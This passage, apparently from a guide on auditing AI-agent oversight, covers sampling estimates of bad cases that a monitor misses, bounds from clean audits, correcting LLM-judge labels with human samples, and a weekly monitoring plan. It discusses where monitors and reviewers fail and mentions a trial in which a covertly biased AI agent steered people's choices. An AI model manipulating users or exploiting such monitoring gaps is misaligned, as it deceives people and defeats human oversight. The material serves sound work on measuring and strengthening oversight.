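The total is 400 bad cases, or 0.4% of all cases. Someone who forgot the weights would see 101 bad cases in 1,000 readings and conclude that about 10% of all the agents' cases were bad.

The two estimates of 200 differ greatly in precision. The 95% interval for the flagged group is about 175 to 225, partly because the auditors read half of those cases. The interval for the unflagged group is about 5 to 1,100. The monitor may therefore have flagged anywhere from about 15% of that week's bad cases to nearly all of them.

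A better split would move most of the readings to the unflagged group. With 100 flagged and 900 unflagged readings, the standard error of the total falls from about 200 to 154, if the true rates match the estimates. The desk can also sample more heavily from unflagged cases that the monitor scored highly, as long as it weights them separately. It still has to read some low-scoring cases to find faults that the monitor can't detect.

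Reading 1,000 cases at ten minutes each takes 167 hours, more than eight weeks of the desk's audit budget. OpenAI sends 5% of cleared activity for further review. Reading the same share of the unflagged cases, a random 5,000, would take 833 hours. If those 5,000 cases contained ten bad ones, the interval would narrow to between about 96 and 370.

### When an audit finds nothing

Suppose that auditors check 60 independent cases and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

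1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

For larger samples, the upper bound is close to 3/k, which Lijo uses for k clean results, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This "rule of three" gives 5% for 60 clean checks, 1% for 300 and 0.1% for 3,000. In the invented week, even a bound of 0.1% would allow up to 100 bad cases among the 100,000 unflagged ones.

The checks have to be independent. If the 60 cases came from six agent sessions, and each session is either entirely sound or entirely bad, the auditors have in effect made only six checks, and the upper bound is 39%.

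A clean audit is also weak evidence without an estimate of the share of failures the auditors catch. If they catch 80%, the bound for 60 clean checks rises from 4.9% to 6.1%. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, it would be 36%.

False alarms distort an audit of rare faults even more. If auditors wrongly call 1% of harmless cases bad, they will report about five harmless cases as bad among the 500 unflagged cases, along with the one that really is bad. The estimate would then be 1,200 bad cases instead of 200. A second person should check every unflagged case that an auditor calls bad, which takes little time because there are so few.

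### Using an AI judge to extend a small human sample

An AI judge is a language model that labels cases in a person's place. It can read all 100,000 cases, but its mistakes may run in one direction, and more labels from the same judge won't remove them. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, uses a small set of human labels to measure the average mistake and correct for it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula, which amounts to

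estimate = judge's average over all cases + average of (human label − judge's label) in a random subset

In an invented example, a judge labels 8% of 10,000 cases harmful. Reviewers then label a random 300 of those cases without seeing the judge's answers. They label 30 harmful, while the judge labeled 24 of the same 300 harmful. The difference is 6/300, or two percentage points, and adding it to the judge's 8% gives a corrected estimate of 10%.

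The 300 human labels alone also give 10%, but with a wider interval. Suppose ten of the 300 cases are harmful only according to the reviewers and four only according to the judge. The corrected interval then runs from about 7.5% to 12.5%, compared with 6.6% to 13.4% for the human labels alone. The desk would need more than 550 human labels to get the same precision without the judge. Without correction, the judge's 10,000 labels give an interval from 7.5% to 8.5%, which is narrow but excludes the corrected figure of 10%.

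More labels from the judge would barely help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 300 human labels. A poor judge can even widen the interval. In this example, that would happen if the judge disagreed with reviewers on more than about 9% of cases, so 90% agreement wouldn't be good enough.

A refined version of the method avoids this by giving the judge's labels a weight estimated from the data. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the weight is near 0 when the judge adds nothing and near 1 when it is accurate. With large samples, the resulting estimate is never less precise than one based on the human labels alone. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time, the weighted version's intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the basic version's.

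*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* cites a finding that the method sometimes does worse than ordinary statistics when there are very few human labels, and the paper's software requires at least 15. That minimum is much too low for rare harms. If 2% of cases are harmful, a random sample of 15 will contain no harmful cases 74% of the time, and such a sample can't show how often the judge misses harm.

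The cases that people label must be a random sample of the cases in the judge's average. A desk can't use its ordinary reviews of flagged cases to correct the judge's labels on unflagged ones, because the judge may make different mistakes there. It can correct the average for each group separately and combine the results with the weights from the previous example. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes another correction that stays unbiased when the mix of cases changes, under an assumption about the judge that the paper calls mild and realistic. That could help a desk whose human labels come from last month, but the desk would have to check the assumption on its own cases.

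### Errors the correction can't remove

The method assumes the human labels are correct. Suppose reviewers catch only 80% of harmful cases and raise no false alarms. If they label 10% of cases harmful, the real figure is 12.5%, but the corrected estimate is still 10%. More human labels of the same quality would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

The correction can also undo the judge's correct answers. In the invented example, the four cases that only the judge called harmful may be real faults that tired reviewers missed, but the formula counts each as a mistake by the judge. Someone should reread all 14 disagreements. Some of the agreements need rereading too, because the reviewers and the judge may have missed the same fault.

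The reviewers' answers must be independent of the judge's. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people used an AI agent that had been covertly assigned to favour one option, and they chose that option 86% of the time. If reviewers see the judge's label first, they may repeat it. The measured difference between their answers and the judge's would then shrink towards zero, and the judge would seem to need no correction.

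### When a judge can replace a second reader

Chen and colleagues tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and pick a winner. For three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes each, they estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, acted as judges. The researchers used a random tenth of the human votes for the correction and repeated the test with 1,000 random splits.

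A 90% interval should contain the true figure about 90% of the time. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the intervals computed from the judge's labels alone never contained it. In one other combination they nearly always did, because the judge's errors happened to cancel out. With the weighted correction, the intervals contained the true figure close to 90% of the time in all six combinations.

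However, it did not save much human work. The corrected intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give intervals of about 24 to 26 points, so these judges did not visibly improve precision. Even in its best comparison, GPT-5.2 matched only 82% of the votes for Claude and 64% of the votes against it. Newer judges may do better, but people's votes are inconsistent, which limits how well any judge can predict them.

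The method looks more promising where judges are accurate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that a sufficiently accurate judge with a correction can give a more precise estimate than human labels alone. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applied the approach to search results and checked it on a public benchmark and in a live comparison of two product versions. Neither setting is much like deciding whether an agent exceeded its instructions.

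All this evidence concerns averages. In the invented example, the correction raised the estimated rate of harm from 8% to 10% but didn't show which cases the judge had got wrong. A judge can therefore take over some of the readings used to estimate a rate, but not a second reading that decides what happens to a particular agent or one that measures how far two people agree.

Camuffo and colleagues advise against AI annotation for high-stakes decisions about individuals, which need an accountable person, and for contested concepts where expert disagreement is meaningful. They also point out that a judge with high average accuracy can distort a comparison if its errors are related to what is being compared. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of actions are harmful in both the old and new versions of an agent. The judge misses a tenth of the old version's harmful actions and four-tenths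 of the new version's, which are subtler, and makes no other mistakes. It is right in 97.5% of all cases, yet its labels show harmful actions falling from 9% to 6%. The desk would need a separate human-reviewed sample for each version to correct this.

Before replacing any second readers with the judge, a desk could have the judge and a second person label the same few hundred cases. A panel that sees neither label could then decide the correct one for each case. The sample should include enough harmful cases to compare how often the judge and the person catch them, since a judge can match people on harmless cases and still miss most of the harmful ones.

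### A one-page plan for the desk

The plan below uses the 120 weekly readings from the earlier table. The thresholds suit the invented desk, and another organisation would have to set its own.

| Check | Sample and frequency | Owner | Trigger | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Every flag, daily | Shift lead | More than 5% of flags wait over an hour | Group related flags and call in another reviewer |
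| Catch rate | 10 seeded cases a week, totalled each quarter | Audit lead | Fewer than 70% caught | Study the missed faults and the time spent on them |
| Agreement | 30 second readings a week, totalled each quarter | Audit lead | Agreement falls by 5 points, or disagreements run mainly one way | Look for interface faults first, then unclear instructions |
| Self-consistency | 10 hidden repeats a week, totalled each quarter | Audit lead | Changed answers run mainly one way | Check for new instructions and ask the reviewers |
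| Drift | 50 anchors a week | Audit lead | The cumulative sum reaches 6 | Recheck the anchors, then recent labels |
| Missed cases | 20 unflagged cases a week | Monitoring engineer | One confirmed bad case | Search for similar cases and adjust the monitor |
| AI judge, if used | The 50 second readings and unflagged cases, weekly | Audit lead | A new model or prompt | Collect new human labels before using its figures |

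The audit lead should report to someone who isn't responsible for the speed of the queue. A shift lead who has to shorten the wait has a reason to postpone second readings and to explain away a poor catch rate.

Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, argue that tests of AI systems should run continuously and prompt an investigation when results worsen, partly because a provider can update a model without notice. The owner of an AI judge should likewise keep comparing its judgments with people's, even when the owner's team has changed nothing.

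Companies have tested their automated monitors more than the people who review the cases those monitors pass on. Pistillo and colleagues report that their organisation, Apollo Research, tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in agents' records. They also report that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic has stated that it didn't extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

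Each report on the desk should put these figures on one page:

- the median and 95th percentile of review latency, with the number of open flags and the age of the oldest
- the share of decisions that came from a time limit, and the flags that AI closed without a person, with their own times
- the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, with intervals
- agreement on "harmful", and the state of the drift chart
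- the share of planned audit readings that reviewers completed

Suppose that the desk asks its reviewers to spend nine minutes on each case instead of ten. The waits follow from the queueing formula, and the catches are invented:

| | Ten minutes a case | Nine minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wait of a new flag | 10.8 min | 4.5 min |
| 5% of new flags wait more than | 38 min | 19 min |
| Seeded faults caught in a quarter | 104 of 130 (80%) | 91 of 130 (70%) |

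Judged by speed alone, the change would look like a success. If one flag in 20 concerns a real problem, the desk receives 48 flags about real problems a week, and at these catch rates it would miss about 14 of them at the faster pace instead of ten. But the 95% interval for the fall in the catch rate runs from just below zero to about 20 points, so even a full quarter's seeded cases are not enough to tell whether the faster pace did any harm.

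A trial that assigns the pace at random, with about 300 seeded cases at each pace, would give a clearer answer. If the desk replaced the 50 weekly anchor readings with extra seeded cases, it could finish the trial in ten weeks, but it would have no drift chart during that time.
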